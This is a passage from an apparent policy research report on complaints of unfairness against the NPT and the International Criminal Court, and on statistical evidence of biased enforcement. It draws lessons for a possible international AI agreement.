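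Husain thought the complaint about disarmament was justified, but he advised that if other countries strengthened the disarmament clause, India should welcome the changes while saying they did not go far enough, so that it could still refuse to sign. He allowed that the government might change its mind, but unless it did, a fairer treaty would probably not have brought India in.

Thirty years later, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, gave the critique its best-known form in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), which asked why deterrence should work for Western countries but not for India. Singh believed that the NPT's members had made the privilege of the five nuclear-weapon states permanent when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. He added that most other countries also benefited from nuclear weapons. Governments from Vancouver to Vladivostok either had them or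 were protected by an ally's, as were Japan, South Korea and Australia. Only Africa and southern Asia were left out. China had meanwhile helped Pakistan's nuclear programme without being penalised. Singh wanted either universal disarmament or equal security for all countries.

Singh's point about allies is a good one, because the treaty's text does not mention their privilege. But inequality was probably not the main reason for the tests. Singh wrote that India's motive was security. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and to a public desire for international recognition. A critic in Himal, a South Asian magazine, argued that the nuclear threat to India had decreased, and that the talk of apartheid had nothing to do with the decision. In a 2016 Brookings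 book chapter, Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States, gives the dispute more weight and traces the tests to "long-festering differences" over the rules.

India's later conduct suggests that it objected more to its own position than to the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. In 2008 it accepted an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules that Pakistan could not get. In 2017 it boycotted negotiations on a treaty that would have bound every country equally.

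Defenders of the NPT reply that more nuclear-armed states would make weak countries less safe. According to Graham and Shaw (1998), the belief that more nuclear powers would harm international security helped to win the treaty's indefinite extension. Thomas Graham led the American campaign for that extension, so he was not neutral, but events in South Asia support the argument. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons within three weeks of India, which reduced the advantage of India's larger army. Nepal and Bangladesh now had two rival states in their region that were openly nuclear-armed, and no influence over either. The argument is a good reason to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but it does not explain why five countries should keep theirs indefinitely, so a government can accept it and still resent the treaty.

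### Refusing the Additional Protocol

Brazil, Argentina and Egypt joined the NPT but declined the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections. More than 140 countries had a protocol in force by the end of 2024, up from about 90 at the end of 2008.

Brazil's 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out accepting any further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Brazil also has technology to protect, including its submarine project and centrifuges of its own design. It partly hid the centrifuges from inspectors in 2004.

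Argentina has said less than Brazil about disarmament. Its governments have argued that the two countries' joint inspectorate gives enough assurance, and have been reluctant to sign the Additional Protocol without Brazil. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 guidelines accept a regional inspectorate as a temporary substitute for the protocol, so neither country has lost much by refusing to sign.

Egyptian governments have said they will accept no new nuclear duties while Israel stays outside the NPT, and they have stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention for a similar reason. Refusing the protocol also spares Egypt more questions like those it faced in 2005 about undeclared experiments, but a wish to hide nuclear work would not explain its position on chemical weapons. It is harder to tell whether Egypt resents the unfairness of Israel's exemption or simply fears Israel's weapons.

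Other critics of the NPT accepted the Additional Protocol. Indonesia, South Africa and Mexico have all pressed the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to disarm, and each has a protocol in force. Resentment was therefore not enough to make a country refuse. The countries that refused also had technology to guard, were waiting for a partner to accept the protocol, or had a nuclear-armed neighbour.

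The objectors had more influence when NPT members tried to set a common standard. Several Western governments wanted the protocol to become a normal requirement for every member without nuclear weapons. At the 2010 review conference, members agreed only to encourage countries to adopt it, and confirmed that each could decide for itself. Inspectors still lack the access the protocol provides in some of the countries where they most want it.

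### A treaty with one rule for everyone

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans its members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and gives no group of members special rights. All the nuclear-armed states and most NATO members boycotted the negotiations, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

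More governments voted for the treaty than were ready to be bound by it. Iran and Saudi Arabia both voted for it, but neither signed when it opened for signature that September. By 30 November 2026, 75 countries were full members and 26 more had signed but not ratified the treaty, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. NATO's members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, have also stayed out, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). The treaty has gained members more slowly than the NPT or the chemical and biological weapons conventions did at the same age, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026).

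The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported that members rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" in the declaration. They could agree on this wording more easily because no member relies on deterrence.

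The ban treaty requires little change from most of its members because they had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT. They must keep whatever safeguards they had when the treaty took effect for them, but those without an Additional Protocol do not have to accept one. In October 2020 the United States urged countries that had ratified the treaty to withdraw. None did, and within days Honduras supplied the fiftieth ratification, the number needed to bring it into force.

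The nuclear-armed states have not changed their behaviour. The number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, to more than 9,700, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). No country has left the NPT to rely on the ban treaty instead, so the ban treaty has not become a rival institution. Its members still obey the NPT's unequal rules and have added a ban that applies equally to every member.

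### Three failed review conferences

NPT members review the treaty about every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus, so a single government can block it. In 2015 the United States blocked the document over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, which would have drawn attention to Israel's arsenal. In 2022 Russia objected to references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces were occupying.

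The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreement, though no government formally blocked one. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft to a decision because he saw that there was no consensus. The main dispute was over Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused to be named in this way. It also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which had been under IAEA safeguards.

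Other governments had already weakened the draft. Two paragraphs, on North Korea's weapons and on nuclear safety at Zaporizhzhia, were cut in the final round, apparently because Russia objected. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific promises on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the cuts to the draft included a call for a successor to New START, criticism of countries that modernise or expand their arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. On the last day, the United States tried to save the section on improving future reviews by having it adopted as a separate decision, but Russia and China opposed this too.

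Analysts disagree about how far double standards explain the failure. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause, though it also criticises the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talk of disarmament. Alexis Cudey, writing for BASIC, argues that the gap between what the five demand of others and what they do themselves has damaged the treaty's authority more than any single crisis.

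Evidence from the final day points to Iran as the immediate cause. Governments without nuclear weapons complained about the weak disarmament language, but none is known to have rejected the draft because of it. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), a conference observer's account, describes widespread indifference among the treaty's usual supporters about whether the weakened draft passed. These supporters may therefore have put less pressure on Washington and Tehran to compromise.

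The dispute over Iran was also partly about double standards. The draft would have named Iran for breaching its safeguards obligations without condemning the two nuclear-armed countries that bombed Iran's sites, and it no longer mentioned North Korea, which has built nuclear weapons. However, Iran's enrichment record would have given it good reason to resist criticism even in a fairer draft.

Resentment of the nuclear powers does not always prevent agreement. In 1985 their arsenals were close to their Cold War peak, and Israel had bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq four years earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union still worked together at that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, and the members reached consensus. In 2015 and 2022, a nuclear-weapon state blocked consensus. Failed conferences are therefore weak evidence that unequal treatment makes weaker states less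 cooperative.

### Whether disarmament affects proliferation

After the 2026 conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the five nuclear-weapon states that they could not count on other countries to keep their side of the bargain whatever the five did about disarmament. So far, researchers have found little evidence that a lack of disarmament leads countries to build nuclear weapons.

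Jeffrey Knopf's *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) examined how disarmament might influence other countries. Disarmament could show that the five recognised nuclear powers were honouring the NPT's bargain, strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons, or make other countries feel less threatened. It could also backfire, since an ally that depends on American nuclear weapons might want its own if the United States disarmed. Knopf weighed these arguments against existing research and diplomatic history, without running a statistical test. He concluded that disarmament probably has a real but modest influence, and that it is more likely to affect how much countries help to strengthen the non-proliferation system than whether they build a bomb.

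In *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2016), Matthew Kroenig tested statistically whether the size of the American arsenal was related to other states' behaviour over more than six decades. He found no relationship with whether states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they supplied sensitive nuclear technology, or how they voted on proliferation in the UN Security Council. The arsenal shrank from more than 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 5,000 by 2010, so a large effect should have been visible.

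Kroenig's test could have missed a smaller effect. The size of the American arsenal is the same for every country in a given year, so its influence is hard to separate from that of other global changes, such as the end of the Cold War. Arsenal size is also a poor measure of unfairness, because the United States belongs to the privileged class whether it has 31,000 warheads or 5,000. Kroenig also did not measure acceptance of stricter inspection, where Knopf's argument implies there should be an effect.

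*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) examines whether the NPT reduced proliferation. Countries that do not want nuclear weapons are the most willing to join, so simply comparing members with non-members would overstate the treaty's effect. The paper corrects for this by estimating how inclined each country was to commit itself to treaties in general, and still finds that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. An openly unequal treaty can therefore restrain its members. A fairer treaty might have restrained them more, but none exists for comparison.

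Rebecca Davis Gibbons attributes much of the NPT's success to American effort. *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) uses diplomatic history to trace how the United States persuaded other countries to join the treaty, extend it in 1995 and adopt the Additional Protocol. Gibbons argues that governments closely tied to the American-led order generally joined readily, while others needed more persuasion, rewards or pressure. On this account, countries joined more out of self-interest and fear than because they believed the rules were fair. Egypt fits this account well, since it ratified the NPT in 1981, when it wanted to buy Western reactors, even though Israel had not joined.

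Gibbons also warns that declining American influence and the growing divide over disarmament threaten the system. If American pressure has made up for the treaty's weak legitimacy, resentment could matter more as that pressure fades.

### Why so few countries leave

Governments have complained for more than fifty years that the NPT is unfair, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The others may have stayed because of the consequences of leaving, so their staying doesn't show that legitimacy matters little. A government that withdraws must give three months' notice and explain its decision to the Security Council, and it risks sanctions, the loss of reactor fuel and neighbours starting weapons programmes. Refusing a voluntary duty breaks no rule and usually has much milder consequences.

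Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would accept a loss of up to 2 units to protest against the treaty's inequality. If leaving the treaty meant a loss of 10 and refusing the Additional Protocol meant a loss of 1, it would refuse the protocol and stay in the treaty. A government that did not care about inequality would also stay, so one cannot tell the two apart by counting withdrawals.

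Refusals to accept new duties are better evidence of whether legitimacy matters. If it does, the most aggrieved governments should refuse even when they have nothing to hide, and become more willing to accept after the five recognised nuclear-weapon states make concessions. If it does not, refusals should depend on whether a country has secrets or commercial interests to protect, and on how much it needs the United States.

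The evidence so far is mixed. Critics saw India's 2008 exemption as a reward for staying outside the treaty, yet countries went on adopting the protocol afterwards. Many of them had little nuclear industry, though, so they gave up little by accepting. Brazil and Egypt have strong grievances, but they also have other reasons to refuse. The 2010 decision to keep the protocol voluntary is better evidence that legitimacy matters, although governments may also have wanted to avoid the inconvenience of more inspections.

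Refusals like these would do more damage to an AI agreement than they have done to the NPT. The materials for a bomb have not changed since 1968, so nuclear inspectors can still work usefully under the original rules. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable AI models with less computing power, so negotiators would often have to revise a compute threshold. Resentful members could obey all the original rules and still make the agreement useless by rejecting the revisions.

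## The International Criminal Court and the charge of bias against Africa

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague applies the same rules to every member country, unlike the NPT, which critics fault for having rules that differ between members. Critics of the ICC object to whom it prosecutes. Since 2002, the court has been able to try individuals, including presidents, for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes when national courts are unable or unwilling to do so. Until June 2022, everyone it had publicly charged was African.

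### How cases reach the court

The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, covers crimes that members' citizens commit anywhere and crimes that anyone commits on a member's territory. The court therefore has jurisdiction over an American soldier who commits a war crime in Afghanistan, which joined in 2003, even though the United States has never joined. Prosecutors investigate a "situation", usually a conflict in one country, and an investigation can begin in three ways.

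A member government can ask the court's prosecutor to investigate a situation in its own country or in another. Uganda referred its own situation in 2003, and the prosecutor charged five commanders of the rebel group the government was fighting, but nobody from the Ugandan army, which was also accused of crimes. A government that invites investigators controls their access to witnesses, which gives the prosecutor a reason not to charge its officials. In March 2022, within a week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 39 member governments, most of them European, asked the prosecutor to investigate. Victims whose governments have many allies can therefore get the court's attention sooner.

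The UN Security Council can refer a situation in any country to the court, even if that country has not joined it. It did so for Darfur, in Sudan, in 2005 and for Libya in 2011. Both resolutions exempted personnel from other non-member countries taking part in UN-authorised operations there from the court's jurisdiction. Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014. Russia, China and the United States have not joined the court, but as permanent members of the Council they can vote to refer other countries to it and veto referrals of their allies.

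The prosecutor can also start an investigation without a referral if the judges agree. The legal criteria are fairly open and leave the prosecutor considerable discretion, according to *The Gatekeeper of the ICC* (Bådagård and Klamberg, 2018). In 2020 the prosecutor closed a preliminary inquiry into British forces in Iraq. She had found reason to believe they committed war crimes, but could not conclude that Britain was shielding suspects from prosecution. In 2021 her successor prioritized crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State over American ones in Afghanistan, citing limited resources. By December 2026, judges had closed the part of that investigation that could have covered American troops, according to Reuters (*ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*, 2026).

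### Counting the cases

| | End of 2016 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations in Africa | 9 | 10 |
| Investigations elsewhere | 1 | 7 |
| Africans publicly charged | 39 | Nearly 60 |
| Others publicly charged | 0 | 15 |

The court opened its first investigation outside Africa, in Georgia, in January 2016, and it had no others by the end of that year. By mid-2025 it had charged 15 people from outside Africa: three men wanted over the 2008 war in Georgia, six Russians, two Israelis, a Hamas commander, two Taliban leaders and a former president of the Philippines. At the end of 2025, everyone it had convicted was still African.

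The court's defenders point to how the nine African investigations began. African governments asked for five of them: Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mali and the Central African Republic, which asked twice. The Security Council referred two. The prosecutor initiated the other two, in Côte d'Ivoire and Kenya, but Côte d'Ivoire's government had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Kenya was the only case in which the prosecutor acted without a request from the government or the Council.

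This answers the charge that the court imposed itself on Africa, but not the charge that it spared countries elsewhere. Smeulers, Weerdesteijn and Holá (2015) tested the second charge in *The Selection of Situations by the ICC* by comparing the prosecutor's choices with the gravity of abuses around the world. They listed the ten worst-affected countries for each year from 2002 to 2011, using databases on armed conflict, political terror and state failure.

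Only three of the eight countries with the gravest violations had joined the court, according to Tilburg University's *International Criminal Court not biased against Africa* (2015). The prosecutor was investigating two of them, Congo and Côte d'Ivoire, and had begun a preliminary inquiry into the third, Afghanistan. The court could act on the other five only with their consent or a referral from the UN Security Council, which referred Sudan but not the other four, including Iraq. Among member countries, the prosecutor was investigating four of the ten worst cases and making preliminary inquiries into three. The researchers concluded that the accusation of bias against the prosecutor was unfounded.

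The study's results leave some room for doubt. All four of those full investigations were in Africa, while Afghanistan waited until 2020 for one and Colombia never had one. Colombia's own courts were prosecuting many suspects, which is a legitimate reason under the statute for not opening an investigation. A comparison of countries also cannot show whether prosecutors chose fairly among suspects within each country. But the study attributes much of the inequality to the court's jurisdiction and to the Security Council, where powerful states can protect themselves before the prosecutor has a case to consider.

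### Who believes that the court is biased

Violence after Kenya's 2007 election killed about 1,100 people and displaced more than 600,000. After Kenya failed to set up its own tribunal, the ICC prosecutor named six suspects in December 2010. They included Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, whose supporters had fought each other. The two men formed an alliance, hired a British marketing firm and ran for president and deputy president, presenting themselves as victims of a biased foreign court. One of their slogans was "a vote for us is a vote of no confidence in the ICC".

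In mid-2010, nearly 70 per cent of Kenyans wanted the six tried in The Hague. Three years later, with Kenyatta and Ruto in office, only 39 per cent said they supported the court. The two polls asked different questions, so the size of the fall in support is uncertain, but observers credit the campaign with changing many minds.

*What Determines Perceptions of Bias toward the International Criminal Court?* (Dancy, Dutton and colleagues, 2019) reports a face-to-face survey of 507 Kenyans in late 2015. Members of Kenyatta's and Ruto's ethnic groups were more likely than others to call the court biased against Africans. People who had suffered or witnessed the post-election violence were much less likely to do so, even if they belonged to those groups.

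Belief in the court's bias therefore depended partly on loyalty to the accused and on what people had lived through. This does not show that the belief was false, and Dancy and colleagues did not try to judge whether it was. The survey took place after the campaign, so it cannot show how much the campaign changed opinion. Still, the findings suggest that a leader under investigation can use a general grievance as a personal defence, which is a risk for any enforcer.

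Explaining the court's rules better may not help much. The court usually defends itself by saying that it acts only when national courts fail. Zvobgo and Chaudoin (2022) tested arguments of this kind on 10,402 people in Georgia, Israel, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States, and found very limited evidence that they increased support for the court.

The case against Kenyatta collapsed in December 2014 and the one against Ruto in April 2016. Prosecutors said Kenya's government had bribed, intimidated and even killed witnesses, while critics blamed the prosecutor's own mistakes.

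### Omar al-Bashir and the first withdrawals

The court issued its first warrant for a sitting head of state, Sudan's Omar al-Bashir, in March 2009. Bashir called the ICC a "colonial court". The African Union asked the Security Council to suspend the case, which the Council can do for a year at a time. When the Council took no action, the union told its members in July 2009 not to cooperate in arresting him.

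Many African members of the court obeyed the African Union instead. Bashir visited Kenya, Chad and other member states without being arrested. In June 2015 South Africa let him fly home from a summit although a judge in Pretoria had ordered the government to keep him in the country. The court reported several of these governments to the Security Council, which did nothing. Malawi hosted Bashir in 2011, but the next year its new president, who was trying to win back foreign aid, gave up hosting an African Union summit rather than receive him again.

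These governments openly ignored a legal duty to arrest Bashir, which is better evidence of lost compliance than any of the protests against the NPT. But African leaders were also protecting one another. In October 2013 the African Union declared that no serving head of state should stand trial before an international court. That rule would have protected them even if the court had chosen its cases evenly.

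In late 2016 Burundi, South Africa and the Gambia gave notice that they would leave the International Criminal Court. South Africa withdrew its notice after its High Court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval. The Gambia's new president, Adama Barrow, reversed the decision of the ruler he had defeated. In February 2017 the African Union adopted a non-binding call for a mass withdrawal, but some members objected and no mass withdrawal followed.

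Burundi left the court in October 2017, complaining that it focused too much on Africa. The prosecutor had begun examining killings by Burundi's security forces in April 2016, six months before the country's parliament voted to leave. The Philippines left in 2019, a year after the prosecutor began examining President Duterte's war on drugs. Leaving takes a year and does not cancel the court's power over crimes committed while the country was a member. In March 2025, after Duterte had fallen out with his successor's government, the police arrested him in Manila and sent him to The Hague.

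### The warrants for Putin and Netanyahu

In March 2023 the court's judges issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. In November 2024 they issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity in Gaza, which Israel denies. These warrants are a rough test of whether unequal treatment was the main reason for African resistance to the court. If it was, warrants for the president of a nuclear power and the prime minister of an American ally should have won back some critics.

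South Africa gives this idea some support. In 2023 it asked Putin to stay away from a summit in Johannesburg, where it would have had to arrest him. That November it joined four other countries in asking the prosecutor to investigate crimes in the Palestinian territories. Armenia joined the court in 2024 and Ukraine in 2025, though both mainly wanted protection from stronger neighbours.

Western governments were less consistent. President Biden called the warrant for Putin justified and the one for Netanyahu outrageous. France said that Netanyahu had immunity because Israel was not a member of the court, but Russia was not a member either, so the same argument would have protected Putin. Neither man has been taken into custody, and some members have openly declined to arrest them. Mongolia received Putin in September 2024, and Hungary received Netanyahu in April 2025.

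Hungary announced during Netanyahu's visit that it would leave the court. Its next government reversed the decision, and Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Build on Hungary's Recommitment to ICC* (2026) welcomed the reversal. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, announced their departures in September 2025, calling the court an instrument of "neocolonial repression". They notified the UN in June 2026, so they remain members until June 2027. In its notice, Burkina Faso called the court "a selective and politicized tool", according to a Human Rights Watch article that allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026) carried. The article adds that none of the three mentioned the atrocities for which their forces face condemnation.

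The three governments made this complaint after the court had charged Putin and Netanyahu, so cases outside Africa did not satisfy them. They have also formed closer ties with Russia. Mali had asked the court to investigate in 2012, under an earlier government. This suggests that the three governments' leaders were more worried about prosecution than about fairness, though their citizens may feel differently.

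Venezuela, under investigation since 2021, announced its departure in July 2026 and alleged geographical bias. Chad gave a different reason for leaving. It announced its withdrawal four days after an American official asked it, on 23 July, to reconsider its membership, according to ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026). The court had just ousted its chief prosecutor, which made it an easier target.

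### American sanctions

The United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor in 2020 over the Afghanistan investigation, and President Biden lifted them the following year. President Trump restored the policy in February 2025, and by October 2026 his administration had imposed sanctions on more than a dozen people, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan.

On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the International Criminal Court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ..." (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). The measures freeze any assets the court has in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. A temporary licence lets the court keep operating for 180 days, and separate exemptions cover information technology, pensions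 and detainees (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court*). The State Department said the delay would give the court's members time to address American concerns. Three of the court's judges are challenging the sanctions against them in court (MLex, *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*).

Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Denmark and the Netherlands jointly rejected the sanctions but admitted that the measures could seriously hamper the court's work, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Trump ellen fordultak a G7 országok* (2026). The court's members moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague because of the sanctions and American visa restrictions, according to Jimenez Martinez's *Governing Under Siege* (2026).

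On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that the immunity of state officials was "of paramount importance" and that the court "must not abuse" its jurisdiction, according to The Insider's *Leaders of Russia, China, and U.S. adopt "peace declaration"* (2026). Reuters described this as a call to exclude sitting heads of state, which is close to the African Union's 2013 demand. Leaders of strong and weak states thus came to share much the same objection to the court, although they had begun with opposite complaints about whom it pursued.

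On 7 December the court's 125 members unanimously agreed to form a group of up to 11 countries to seek an end to the sanctions. The group cannot make decisions for the other members. The members did not adopt American demands to limit investigations of political and military leaders. The temporary licence will expire on 7 April 2027 unless Washington relents.

### What carries over to AI

The warrants won the court some support from governments that had accused it of sparing powerful states, but they also put its staff, funds and suppliers at risk. An AI inspectorate that accused the United States or China of a breach could face the same trade-off, and South Africa's approval would not make up for losing the services of an American bank or software company.

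The comparison may exaggerate the danger, however. The main US legal objection is that the United States never joined the court and so never accepted its authority. It could not use that argument against inspectors if it had signed an AI agreement. It might also tolerate a finding against a company or a data centre more easily than a warrant for an ally's prime minister.

Policing AI would be harder in other ways. The ICC can wait years for suspects to lose office or travel to a country that will arrest them, as it did with Duterte. Inspectors trying to prevent a dangerous training run would have weeks or months, and arresting an official afterwards would not remove the model. Inspectors would need access to the computers during the run, and the suspected government would usually control that access. They would also need funds and technical services that no single government could cut off.

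## Statistical studies of who gets punished

Smeulers and colleagues compared the International Criminal Court's choice of what to investigate with a list of the world's worst abuses, including those it had not investigated. Political scientists have applied the same method to larger datasets on suspended loans, aid cuts and public condemnations. They have mostly found that governments with powerful allies are punished less than others for similar conduct. None of these studies concerns AI, but their methods would work on the records of an AI agreement.

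### How to measure bias

A list of punished states cannot show bias, because it leaves out states that committed the same violations and were not punished. To test for bias, a researcher needs to know about every violation and how serious it was.

Suppose an AI inspectorate records 20 violations by allies of the leading enforcer and 20 by its rivals. It punishes 5 of the allies' violations and 10 of the rivals', so rivals seem to face twice the risk of punishment. But the difference disappears when a researcher compares severe and mild violations separately.

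| | Violations | Punished | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies, severe | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Rivals, severe | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Allies, mild | 16 | 2 | 12.5% |
| Rivals, mild | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |

The inspectorate treated both groups alike within each grade. It punished rivals more often because more of their violations were severe.

Suppose that the allies really committed 12 severe violations, as many as the rivals, but inspectors visited the allies less often and missed 8 of those violations. The allies' true rate of punishment for severe violations is then 3 in 12, or 25 per cent, a third of the rivals' rate. A researcher who had only the inspectorate's records would still calculate 75 per cent for both groups and find no bias.

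Lenient grading can hide bias too. If inspectors found every violation but recorded four severe ones by allies as mild, and nobody punished those four, the true punishment rate for severe violations by allies would be 3 in 8, or 37.5 per cent.

Four cases are also too few to distinguish fair treatment from considerable favouritism. If the inspectorate had only a 50 per cent chance of punishing each severe violation by an ally, it would still punish at least three out of four about 31 per cent of the time by chance.

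Most of the studies use regression, which serves the same purpose as the table but can adjust for many characteristics at once, such as a country's wealth, population and wars. It cannot adjust for anything the researcher has not measured, or correct for violations missing from the records.

### Suspended loans in Africa

The IMF pays out its loans in instalments and can stop when a borrower misses its targets. Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to examine how often the IMF suspended loans and for how long. A missed target usually stops the payments automatically, without discussion by the IMF's executive board. But the board must approve a return to lending, and it can soften the conditions. Stone therefore expected political influence to affect mainly how long a suspension lasted.

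The results fit this expectation. A steep fall in a central bank's reserves, one of the IMF's usual criteria, made a suspension more likely but had no clear effect on how long it lasted. Suspensions were shorter for countries with ties to the main lenders. Stone estimated that they were almost 17 months shorter for members of the CFA franc zone, a group of mostly former French colonies whose currency France guarantees, and about a year shorter for members of the Commonwealth. The model predicted an average suspension of less than 6 months for the countries that received the most American aid and almost 24 months for those that received the least.

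These estimates are imprecise. At 95 per cent confidence, CFA membership shortened a suspension by at least six months, but the effect of Commonwealth membership could be anywhere from two weeks to two years. Stone also had to infer the dates of suspensions, mainly from records of loan payments, and fill gaps in the economic data with statistical estimates.

Stone doubts that countries close to France or Britain corrected their policies faster than other borrowers. If their policies had been better, they should also have stayed in good standing longer between suspensions, and they did not. The model adjusted for reserves, credit growth and other economic indicators, but not for the structural reforms that the IMF also demands, so some of the apparent favouritism could reflect progress on those reforms.

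A suspension can have little to do with a borrower's economic policy. Pakistan, which is outside the African data, lost access to IMF money after testing nuclear weapons and regained it in 2001 when it agreed to help the United States against the Taliban. According to Stone, its economic management was poor throughout.

Countries that received a lot of American aid lost their good standing more often. With 95 per cent confidence, a country that received no American aid stayed in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did at the height of its aid. Stone explains that a government has less reason to keep to its targets if it expects only a short suspension. Aid from France, Britain and other rich countries had no such effect, which suggests that the cause was not aid itself damaging economic policy. Selective enforcement therefore seems to have weakened compliance among the favoured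 states, as one would expect if they complied mainly to avoid punishment. The study did not test whether other borrowers also complied less because they resented the favouritism.

The study also bears on who should control enforcement. Roland Vaubel had argued that IMF staff cause lax enforcement, because they want to lend and only the member governments have an interest in restraining them. If he were right, enforcement would be strictest in the countries that the leading members care about most. Stone found that it was laxest there, and recommended making the IMF more independent of those members.

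### Aid cuts for human rights abuses

Rich countries often promise to cut aid to governments that abuse their citizens. *Rewarding Human Rights?* (Nielsen, 2013) tested whether they do, using data on aid from 17 donors to 118 developing countries between 1981 and 2004. A 0-to-8 index measured torture, disappearances, killings by the state and political imprisonment in each recipient country. The model adjusted for factors including poverty, population, trade, war, colonial history and earlier aid.

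On average, donors punished abuses. Economic aid, such as money for roads or debt relief, fell by roughly 6 per cent for each one-point rise in abuses. Aid for health, education and other social services did not clearly fall, because donors try not to punish the poor for what their government does. Studies of total aid alone therefore underestimate the penalty.

The size of the cut depended heavily on a country's ties to the donor:

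| Recipient's ties to the donor | Change in economic aid after a one-point rise in abuses |
|---|---|
| Military ally | Slight increase |
| Not an ally | About −7% |
| Not an ally, but borders one | −14% |
| Votes with the donor on nearly every UN vote | +9% |
| Votes with the donor about half the time | −6% |
| Votes against the donor nearly every time | −22% |

Nielsen suggests that donors give more to a friendly government under pressure because they fear a less friendly one would replace it. Donors that had signed more human rights treaties, or had better records at home, were no more likely to punish abuses elsewhere. The findings on allies and UN voting held up well when Nielsen changed the model, but the finding that donors treated allies' neighbours more harshly often disappeared.

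Publicity also seemed to increase punishment. Countries lost more than 15 per cent of their economic aid when the *New York Times* covered their abuses heavily, and about 6 per cent when the press ignored them, though this difference was not statistically significant in many versions of the model. If the difference is real, a government can reduce its punishment by keeping reporters out, much as a state could avoid punishment under an AI agreement by keeping inspectors away from a data centre.

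The index of abuses is partly based on reports by the US State Department. If American officials describe an ally's conduct too kindly, its abuses will look milder in the data than they were, and the study will underestimate how much donors favour their allies. The index also gives the same score to 50 political killings as to 5,000. Nielsen measured the aid that donors promised rather than what they paid out, because figures on payments to each sector were unreliable for most of the period.

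The reason for a penalty can also change over time. Sudan lost American aid in 1988 because it had fallen behind on its debts. After a coup in 1989, the United States kept the restrictions because of military rule and human rights abuses, and later also because of Sudan's alleged support for terrorism. A researcher who recorded only the first reason or only the later ones would either miss the human rights sanctions or mistake why the cuts began.

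### Condemnation by other governments

Governments might be expected to criticise each other more evenly than they cut each other's aid, because criticism is easier. *The Politics of Shame* (2006), by James Lebovic and Erik Voeten, examines the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose member governments voted on whether to condemn other governments publicly. It compares the commission's actions and its members' votes from 1977 to 2001 with the conduct of the countries concerned. Lebovic and Voeten found that power and political ties strongly influenced the commission's choice of targets during the Cold War, but that a country's actual human rights record mattered more afterwards.

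Bias can therefore shrink when the rivalry behind it ends, but an AI agreement led by the United States and China would have to work while its leading members were still rivals. The two periods compared also differed in many other ways. Even after the improvement, the commission remained unpopular, partly because governments with bad human rights records sought seats on it to protect themselves. The UN replaced it with the Human Rights Council in 2006.

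Condemnation could also lead to a loss of aid. According to Nielsen, later work by Lebovic and Voeten found that powerful states pressed multilateral agencies to withdraw aid from violators, but did not make extra cuts to the aid they gave directly.

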